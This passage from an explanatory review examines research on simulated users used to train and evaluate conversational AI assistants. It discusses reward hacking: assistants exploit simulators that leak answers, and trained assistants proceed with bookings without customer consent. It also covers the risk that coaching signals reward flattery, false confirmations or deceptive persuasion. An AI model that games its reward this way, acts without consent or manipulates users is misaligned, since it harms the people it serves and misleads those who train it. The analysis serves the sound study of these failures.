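Zheng and colleagues warn that training on task success alone could encourage this kind of reward hacking. They didn't train an assistant to test this, so their percentages describe conversations, not the effects of training. Phan and colleagues, in *MIMESIS*, also found that leading models acting as simulated users make tasks easier than real users do.

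The percentages also overstate how often the customer helped the assistant. The 12 checks cover inventing facts and revealing information too early, but also faults that don't make the assistant's task easier, such as leaving out the stop signal or repeating a sentence. The most common fault on retail tasks was breaking a constraint in the brief, for instance by leaking information or accepting a forbidden option. This happened in 39% to 47% of conversations with the other simulators and in 22% with ARGUS.

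A language model made these judgments, and the researchers checked a sample of 90 conversations themselves. Their agreement with the model was 0.81 overall, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.60 on broken constraints and 0.50 on conditional instructions like those in the train example. The faults most likely to help an assistant are therefore among the hardest to identify reliably.

Simulated customers can also spoil a conversation that the assistant handled well. On the retail tasks, replacing the basic 235-billion-parameter simulator with the ARGUS version raised the same assistant's success rate from 50.4% to 64.4%. Evidently, some of its earlier failures happened because the customer forgot a request or left too soon. In training, such failures lower the reward for good behaviour. On the airline tasks, however, the same change lowered the success rate from 47.2% to 42.4%.

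Using task success to choose training data for a simulator can make these faults worse. Zheng and colleagues trained simulators on two selections of example conversations. One kept every customer message from successful conversations, and the other kept individual messages that passed a check of the customer's behaviour. Simulators trained on the first selection generally behaved less faithfully. Some customers in the examples that only this selection accepted had made the task easier by giving information away. Such customers could also end up in an assistant's warm-up data when developers choose it by outcome alone, as Baidu's team did, because conversations with an overly helpful customer are more likely to succeed.

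### When the simulated user knows the answer

An assistant can also reach a correct answer because the simulated user supplies it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues, who proved the bound on the sim-to-real gap, trained a four-billion-parameter Gemma model on two tasks. In the first, the assistant helps a user revise a document. The reward is the final document's BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences it shares with a reference version. In the second, the assistant helps a student with a mathematics problem, and a language model checks the final answer against the known solution.

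The simulated user's prompt contains the reference document or the solution, so the user can tell whether the assistant is making progress but can also give the answer away.

According to Wang, Yuan and colleagues, ordinary prompted users blindly accept wrong answers and reveal right ones too early, and the assistant learns to exploit this. They don't report how often either happens. In their design, accepting a wrong answer can't produce undeserved reward. If a student accepts 12 when the solution is 10/9 and ends the conversation, the assistant still gets 0 and only loses the chance to correct its mistake. But revealing the right answer can raise the reward, because if the student asks, "So it's 10/9, right?", the assistant only has to agree.

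To make the simulated user more realistic, the team fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on example conversations, 1,860 for mathematics and 16,028 for editing. The paper's introduction and method sections describe these as real human conversations, but according to its implementation details, another language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user. The smaller model therefore learned to imitate a larger one, so the experiment does not test training on human behaviour.

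The table shows the results with their variation over three runs. Qwen3-235B simulated the user in all the tests and also judged the mathematics answers.

| Assistant | Document editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3 ± 0.6 |
| Trained on stored conversations | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0 ± 0.0 |
| Trained with prompted user | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3 ± 3.4 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5 ± 1.3 |

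In document editing, training with the prompted user left the assistant about six points worse than no training, even though the reward always came from a comparison with the reference document. Conversations also grew from about 2,500 tokens to 4,000. An accurate check of the outcome evidently doesn't prevent a poor simulator from making the assistant worse. In mathematics, the fine-tuned user's advantage over the prompted one was only 2.2 points, well within the variation between runs.

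Leaks could explain the editing result. If the prompted user reveals the intended text, the assistant does not need to learn how to ask for it. But the fine-tuned user also imitated the model that played the user in the tests, so the assistant trained with it had practised with a similar partner. A test with people, or with an unrelated simulator, would help separate these explanations.

Suh and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for simulators trained on human behaviour, because they used messages from real people and then tested the assistant with other people. But the reward came from judges, and the benefit was not significant in mathematics or coding, where answers are easiest to check.

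### Training with less informative users

*LOGIGEN* recommends more varied simulated users, including different underlying models, a range of personas, and customers who interrupt or behave imperfectly. Bao and colleagues tested one kind of imperfection by replacing some sentences in the simulated customer's replies with "[inaudible]" before the assistant read them. The customer itself was unchanged and was not told which sentences were missing. If the order number was lost, the assistant had to ask for it again or look it up.

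They used GRPO to train Qwen3.5 models with two and four billion parameters on the retail tasks of τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. The table gives the larger model's success rates in per cent when replies are complete and when each sentence has a 40% chance of being masked.

| Customer in training | τ²-bench, complete | τ²-bench, masked | ToolWOZ, complete | ToolWOZ, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
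| None (untrained) | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Complete replies | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 40% masked | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |
| Mixture of masking levels | 51.0 | 43.1 | 86.1 | 77.8 |
| Masking increased gradually | 52.9 | 42.2 | 86.5 | 75.4 |

Training with masked replies did not reliably help the assistant deal with masked replies. The best mixture gained about two or three points over training with complete replies, which is less than the difference of as much as 6.1 points among three training runs with identical settings. This doesn't contradict the benefit of a higher temperature, because temperature varies what the customer writes, whereas masking removes information the assistant needs to succeed.

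Telling the assistant that replies might be incomplete didn't work either. On ToolWOZ, this instruction made it ask five times as often after a masked reply, but success barely changed. A separate experiment replayed 150 conversations from a point where something appeared to have been lost. Restoring the customer's original reply improved the result by 11.0 points. Asking the customer once to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, but asking after every masked reply recovered only 12%.

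A more precise way of assigning credit did help. Before each action, the assistant privately wrote down what the task required, what was still missing and what it had tried. The training program then compared turns from different rollouts that had reached the same situation, for instance when the assistant knew the area and the number of guests but not the day. If asking for the day led to a successful booking and booking without it led to failure, the question got more credit than the premature booking.

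This method, which also included a short warm-up, raised the larger model's success with masked customers on ToolWOZ to 81.5%, compared with 74.8% for ordinary GRPO trained with the same masking. An assistant trained by the new method with only complete replies reached 80.8% with masked customers, so most of the benefit did not depend on practising with them. On τ²-bench, the new method beat training with mixed masking by only one point for the larger model. The same simulator played the customer throughout, and nobody tested the assistants with people who naturally leave out information.

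### What a correct database leaves out

Many conversations have no target state. When a person wants comfort after an argument, or help deciding whether to change jobs, there is no correct final database state to check against. Developers can create a target anyway, but it may penalize good results. In document editing, BLEU compares the result with one reference version, so an equally good revision in different words gets a lower score. Database targets can have a similar problem. If the customer would be happy with either of two flights and the target contains only one, booking the other earns a 0.

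Even when the target is right, the database doesn't record how the assistant treated the customer. An assistant can be rude, ask the same question four times and still produce the correct reservation. The customer-service assistants trained by Bao and colleagues showed one such problem. When customers gave complete replies, they said 28.7 sentences per conversation to the assistant trained with 40% masking, compared with 19.1 to the assistant trained with complete replies. The reward didn't reflect that customers had to say roughly 50% more.

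Consent is a more serious omission. The policy in Baidu's travel example requires the assistant to summarise each change and wait for an explicit yes before making it. The database can reject a ticket that lacks a manager's approval, but its tables don't show whether the customer agreed to buy it. Yao and colleagues had already acknowledged this gap in τ-bench. Bao and colleagues measured how training affects the assistant's behaviour when masking has removed the customer's yes. The untrained four-billion-parameter assistant asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training on the database check with customers whose replies were always complete, it went ahead 78% of the time.

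The likely reason is that simulated customers usually agree to what they have just asked for. Waiting for their answer hardly ever changes the final database, so the reward gives the assistant little reason to wait. A real customer might say no. Developers could reward an assistant only if the customer consented before each change, but a program can't check that from the database. A model would have to read the conversation and decide whether a reply like "sure, I guess" counts as consent.

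## The simulated user's own score compared with a separate judge

A transcript doesn't always show what the user thought of the conversation. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, describes a customer who writes politely about a stuck refund, thanks the agent and then rates the conversation 1 out of 5 for being "too convoluted". A judge that reads only the messages could easily give it a 4. A simulated user that supplies its own reward could, in principle, include dissatisfaction it never expressed. This is the best argument for a coupled design, which also needs only one model call instead of two.

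### What users leave unsaid

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, asked 1,058 people to chat with an assistant and privately note why they sent each message and how they reacted to each reply. One person preparing for a trip found the assistant's checklist generic because it ignored the conference they were travelling to, but their next message only asked for a structured breakdown. Leading language models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversation. When a model was given the thoughts, its predictions of what users would do next improved by 41.7% in relative terms.

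Judges also struggle to predict the ratings that people give. Potteiger had GPT-5.4 read 70,450 customer-support conversations and estimate each customer's satisfaction. For the 3,911 conversations that customers had rated, the estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.47. The model identified only 31% of the low ratings, and about half of the conversations it flagged as unsatisfactory had actually received a low rating. Potteiger works for the company that sells this kind of analysis, which gives the modest figures some credibility. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports a worse result for a tool that writes personalised research reports. Four language-model judges saw the same material as the users, plus six examples, but their predictions of which outputs users would like were no more accurate than always giving the most common answer.

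People want different things, which is part of the difficulty. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of people who had worked on the same document topic with the same assistant. In 78.5% of the pairs, the two people gave the assistant different ratings, and no general rubric could predict both. The ratings differed by more than one point out of ten in 41.9% of the pairs.

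However, these results concern real users, who have thoughts even if nobody records them, whereas a simulated user's private thoughts are text that a language model generates from its brief and the conversation. This text helps an assistant serve people better only if it resembles what people in that situation would think. A developer can also give a separate judge the same brief, or information about a particular person. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), for example, an evaluator receives a user's past ratings and conversations before scoring a new reply. Coupling is therefore useful only if a model playing the user predicts people's reactions better than a judge with the same information, or costs less to run.

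### Private evaluations written by Gemini

Naous and colleagues tested this idea at Google with the simulated users described earlier, which write a private evaluation, including a thought and a rating from 1 to 5, before each visible reply. The WildChat conversations contain only what people typed, so the team had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 238,636 evaluations to train the simulated users on.

Gemini read the conversation up to and including the user's next message, then inferred what the user must have thought just before typing it. The next message can reveal problems that a judge reading only the assistant's code might miss. If it is a pasted error report, for example, the code evidently failed. A simulator trained on these labels learns to anticipate such failures.

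But only 14% of the labelled messages contained a complaint and 1% contained praise. In the other 85%, the user continued without giving either, and Gemini had to guess the user's opinion. In one example from its instructions, the user asks for a script that uses awk, and the assistant uses a different tool. The user replies that the script works and asks how to run it every night. The example's answer is a rating of 3 and the thought that the assistant ignored the instruction, though the user may have been annoyed or may no longer have cared. The private rating is therefore partly a judge's opinion, written as if by the user.

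Naous and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on this data. The 12-billion-parameter simulator's language was more human-like when it was trained to write the full evaluation instead of the rating alone, but its ratings correlated slightly less with Gemini's (0.426 instead of 0.447).

### Do the ratings match those of real people?

A better test uses the 909 conversations in SimulatorArena. In these, 107 people worked with nine assistants on mathematics problems or documents and rated the interaction from 1 to 10. The simulators read each conversation and rated every assistant message. Naous and colleagues then compared the average of those ratings with the person's own rating. The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if both sets of ratings put the conversations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

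| Size of simulator | Prompted to play the user | Trained with private evaluations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.244 | 0.384 | +0.140 |
| 12 billion | 0.295 | 0.401 | +0.106 |
| 27 billion | 0.343 | 0.383 | +0.040 (not significant) |

Training clearly helped the two smaller models. For the smallest, most of the improvement came from document writing, where the correlation rose from 0.073 to 0.273. Its increase in mathematics, from 0.378 to 0.440, was not significant. Larger prompted models did better, but the trained ones stayed at about 0.4 whatever their size. This limit may come from Gemini's labels, or from differences between people that don't show in the conversation.

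The table doesn't compare the simulated user with a separate judge. Dou and colleagues report much higher correlations for GPT-4o as a judge of the same human conversations, 0.83 for mathematics and 0.89 for documents. But they first averaged the ratings within 27 groups, such as all conversations with one assistant at one difficulty level. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals, so these correlations can't be compared with 0.384, which is for single conversations. It is unknown whether the judge that Naous and colleagues used in training would have matched these people better or worse than the simulator did.

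Even a perfect prediction of satisfaction may be a poor reward when the user can't see whether the task succeeded. In *GAUGE* (2026), a study of 25 customer-service-style agents, a panel of people rated conversations whose outcomes a program could check. The conversations that the panel found satisfactory had a failure rate of 57.5%, about the same as the 57.3% for the whole sample. One transcript deliberately cut off in the middle of the task earned no reward from the program, but people rated it 4.6 out of 7, higher than any other deliberately damaged version. A separate judge has an advantage on tasks like these because it can ignore how satisfied the user was. Two leading language models that judged the conversations against the business's rules agreed with the program's results much more closely than the panel did.

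### The same assistant trained with each source of reward

Naous and colleagues then compared the two sources of reward. They used GRPO to train copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters, on three-turn conversations with a four-billion-parameter simulated user. Either the simulated user or a separate 14-billion-parameter judge rated each reply, and the reward was the average rating. For the final test, each assistant answered 1,024 WildBench tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked how many of the listed requirements the assistant had met.

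| Simulated user in training | Source of reward | Requirements met | Compute (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 28.78 ± 0.17% | – |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.79 ± 0.70% | 5.26 |
| Prompted | Its own rating | 40.52 ± 0.24% | 2.10 |
| Fine-tuned without private evaluations | Separate judge | 40.59 ± 0.19% | 5.29 |
| Trained with private evaluations | Separate judge | 41.08 ± 0.97% | 5.48 |
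| Trained with private evaluations | Its own rating | 41.44 ± 0.63% | 2.45 |

Training with any of these rewards added at least 11 points, while using the simulated user's own rating instead of the separate judge's gave scores that were higher by 0.36 points with the trained simulator and 0.73 with the prompted one. But the ± figures show only how much the score varied when the same trained assistant answered the test three times. They don't include the variation that usually occurs between separate training runs, so the two rewards appear to have worked about equally well.

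The last two rows are harder to interpret because Gemini wrote the labels used to train the trained simulator to rate, and also graded the final test. That simulator's ratings may therefore have taught the assistant to produce responses that Gemini rates highly. This can't explain the result for the prompted simulator, which wasn't trained on Gemini's ratings and still matched the judge.

The saving in compute is much clearer. With the trained simulator, dropping the judge reduced the total by 55%, from 5.48 to 2.45 × 10¹⁹ operations. Much of this saving comes from dropping a large model rather than from combining the two roles. If compute is proportional to model size, switching to a separate four-billion-parameter judge would reduce the total to about 3.3 × 10¹⁹ and achieve 70% of the saving.

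However, a small judge might not be good enough. When Naous and colleagues used one with three billion parameters, the assistants met only 32.5% of the requirements with the prompted simulator and 34.8% with the trained one. The four-billion-parameter simulators did far better when they rated the replies themselves. Playing the user may help a small model judge, or the small judge may have done worse because it came from an older model family than the simulators. To separate the two explanations, the same four-billion-parameter model would have to score the conversations in a separate call, without playing the user.

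### Why equal test scores say little about reward hacking

A coupled design should do worst when the assistant can please the user without helping them, and this experiment gave the assistant few chances to do that. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, the user couldn't see that the tool had failed. WildChat users mostly ask for text or code, and the simulated user sees everything the assistant produces, though it may still miss invented facts.

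The assistant also had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable one might find ways to exploit the reward that it didn't. Naous and colleagues trained only one size of model and report test scores only for the finished assistants. Their training curves show the reward rising, but it would also rise if the assistant were exploiting it. Baldo and colleagues noticed the problem in their counselling experiment only because they kept measuring quality during training.

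The final test would miss many forms of manipulation. It grades one reply to a stored conversation, so an assistant cannot win a user's trust in one turn and use it in a later one. Suh and colleagues, whose procedure Naous and colleagues adopted, found that an assistant can do well on this test without practising whole conversations. They trained one on single replies to real conversations, with the same judges but no simulated user. Of the assistants trained with simulated users, only the one trained with their most human-like simulator consistently matched or beat it. They note that the test favours the single-reply assistant because it has exactly the same format as that assistant's training.

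The study also did not check for manipulation, such as whether the assistant flattered users, made false claims or treated vulnerable people differently. The WildBench requirements only describe what a good answer to a particular request contains. No people talked to the trained assistants.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues came closest to testing for reward hacking when they replaced RLVER's emotion score with a separate rater. This only slightly weakened the influence of validation-seeking users, probably because the rater could still read their pleased replies. A more informative comparison would be to train a capable assistant for longer in a setting like the failed bookings, once with the user's rating as the reward and once with the rating of a judge that sees the tool's output, and count the false confirmations in each case.

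### Using private reactions as advice

The method Phan and colleagues use in *MIMESIS* falls between scoring by the simulated user and scoring by a separate judge. The environment supplies the reward, and the simulated user's private reactions become written advice to the assistant.

Ordinary language models can be too easy to deal with when they simulate users. In a comparison on τ-bench, different models played the user while GPT-5.5 always acted as the assistant. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the user. Two smaller Qwen models that had not been trained as simulators lowered its success rate by about 15 points. With purpose-built simulators, the rate stayed within 10.3 points of the rate with real people.

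The MIMESIS simulator, whose larger version has nine billion parameters, first learned to predict people's messages in a large collection of human conversations. It then learned to write a private thought before each message, using the notes from *ThoughtTrace*. Unlike Gemini's labels, these notes came from the people who had the conversations. Finally, reinforcement learning taught it 13 habits that Phan and colleagues identified in the same data, such as refusing to answer a clarifying question. The most common habit was judging an answer by an unstated standard, which supports the argument that transcripts leave out part of what users want.

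The team froze this simulator and used it to train Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter assistant, in the UserRL environments. The assistant learned from the ordinary task reward and from a second signal, which they call coached on-policy self-distillation:

1. The assistant writes a reply $y$ to the conversation so far, $H$.
2. The simulated user writes a private thought about the reply and then its next visible message.
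3. A coaching model reads all of this and writes a short note $h$ on how the reply could have been better.
4. A copy of the assistant, the teacher, reads the note and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the original reply. The assistant makes the same calculation without the note.
5. Training makes the tokens of the reply more likely, giving more weight to those that the note made more likely.

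For token $k$, the weight $g_k$ depends on the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$\Delta_k = \log \pi(y_k \mid H, h, y_{<k}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid H, y_{<k}), \qquad g_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5\Delta_k}}$$

Suppose the assistant had a 20% chance of writing a certain word. If the note raises this to 30%, the word gets a weight of 0.88. If the note lowers it to 10%, the weight is 0.03, and if the note makes no difference, the weight is 0.5. The program multiplies this second signal by 0.01 before adding it to the GRPO loss. The teacher is never used to write a better reply, so the assistant learns only from words it has already written. After training, the assistant works without notes or access to anyone's thoughts.

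### Results with nine unfamiliar simulated users

Phan and colleagues tested the assistants in eight environments with nine simulated users that were not used in their training. The assistant trained with GPT-5.5 as the user scored 26.1 on average. Replacing GPT-5.5 with MIMESIS raised the score to 29.5, and adding the coaching raised it to 31.1. Both changes raised the score with all nine users, although the gain from coaching ranged from 0.2 to 2.6 points.

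The table shows this separately for each of the five training environments. Each figure is the average over the nine users, except in PersuadeGym, where the average excludes Claude Opus 5.

| Environment | Before training | GPT-5.5 as user | MIMESIS as user | MIMESIS with coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | 6.4 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| TurtleGym | 18.2 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 31.3 |
| FunctionGym | 1.0 | 6.3 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
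| TauGym | 2.4 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| PersuadeGym | 44.0 | 34.6 | 43.7 | 45.0 |

Coaching did not help in every environment, although it raised the overall average. That average counts every test task equally, and TravelGym supplies nearly half of them. TravelGym's 3.6-point rise is enough to account for the entire overall gain. Scores also rose in TurtleGym but fell in FunctionGym and TauGym. Replacing GPT-5.5 had its largest effect in FunctionGym, which has no language-model user in Qian and colleagues' design. That gain may have carried over from other environments, or it may be due to chance differences between training runs.

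PersuadeGym is the only one of the five that does not separate the roles, because its reward is still the simulated user's own change of mind. It is also the only one in which training brought no real improvement with unfamiliar users. Training with GPT-5.5 made the assistant about nine points less persuasive. This fits the concern that an assistant learns what persuades one particular simulator, though with only 42 test statements and a high starting score, the assistant may instead have learned little about persuasion. Results also depended heavily on the listener. The coached assistant scored 68.7 with GPT-5.6 and 9.5 with Kimi-K3.

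Claude Opus 5 refused to play the person being persuaded. The environment recorded each refusal as an unchanged opinion and gave a reward of zero, so every assistant paired with this simulator scored zero. When the reward is based on what the simulated user says, a fault in the simulator looks the same as a failure by the assistant.

### Does coaching reopen the path that separate rewards closed?

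Separating the reward from the simulated user was meant to stop the assistant from raising its reward by changing the user's private state, but coaching lets that state affect training in a new way. The assistant's message shapes the user's thought, the thought shapes the note, and the note determines which words get more weight. If a compliment makes the user think "what a pleasant assistant", the coach may advise more warmth, which gives the complimentary words a higher weight. A false confirmation could gain weight in the same way, because the user would have nothing to complain about if it believed the confirmation.

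The pressure is weaker than in a coupled design because training doesn't maximise a score for the simulated user's mood, and the coach can in principle disregard a thought that only expresses pleasure. A false confirmation still lowers the reward from the database check, and the coaching signal has a small multiplier.

However, that reward can't act as a counterweight when every conversation in a GRPO group earns the same reward, because then only the coaching changes the assistant. Before training, the assistant succeeded in about 2.4% of TauGym tasks. If attempts succeed independently at that rate, 82% of groups of eight contain no success. In those groups, the assistant learns only from the coach's interpretation of the simulated user's reactions.

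Phan and colleagues prove that coaching improves the expected task reward under a certain condition. At every point the coached policy can reach, the words that get more weight must tend to be those that lead to higher reward, or in symbols,

$$\text{Cov}(Q, w) \ge 0,$$

where $Q$ is the expected future reward after choosing a word and $w$ is the average weight that coaching gives it. Notes that favour flattery at the expense of the task would violate the condition. The experiments don't measure this covariance. And in PersuadeGym, $Q$ itself measures how far the simulated user's opinion moves, so the condition could hold perfectly for an assistant that persuades by deception.

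In one example from the paper, the assistant is supposed to argue against a law that would make companies disclose climate information, but its replies keep strengthening the user's support for the law. The simulated user's private thoughts describe the arguments as repetitive, while its visible messages show that it still supports the law and is unsure only about how it would work. The suggested note advises the assistant to acknowledge the value of transparency first, and then question whether it requires a legal mandate. This is ordinary rhetorical advice, but it is based partly on the listener's private thoughts, and the same procedure could help persuade someone who ought not to be persuaded.

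Phan and colleagues acknowledge that task rewards can favour manipulation and that they did not measure effects on users' autonomy, trust or long-term welfare. They also didn't test the assistants with people. It is therefore unclear whether coaching leads to flattery or deception. The failed-booking task would be a good test, because a coach that reads only the conversation and the user's thoughts would have no information about whether the booking had failed.
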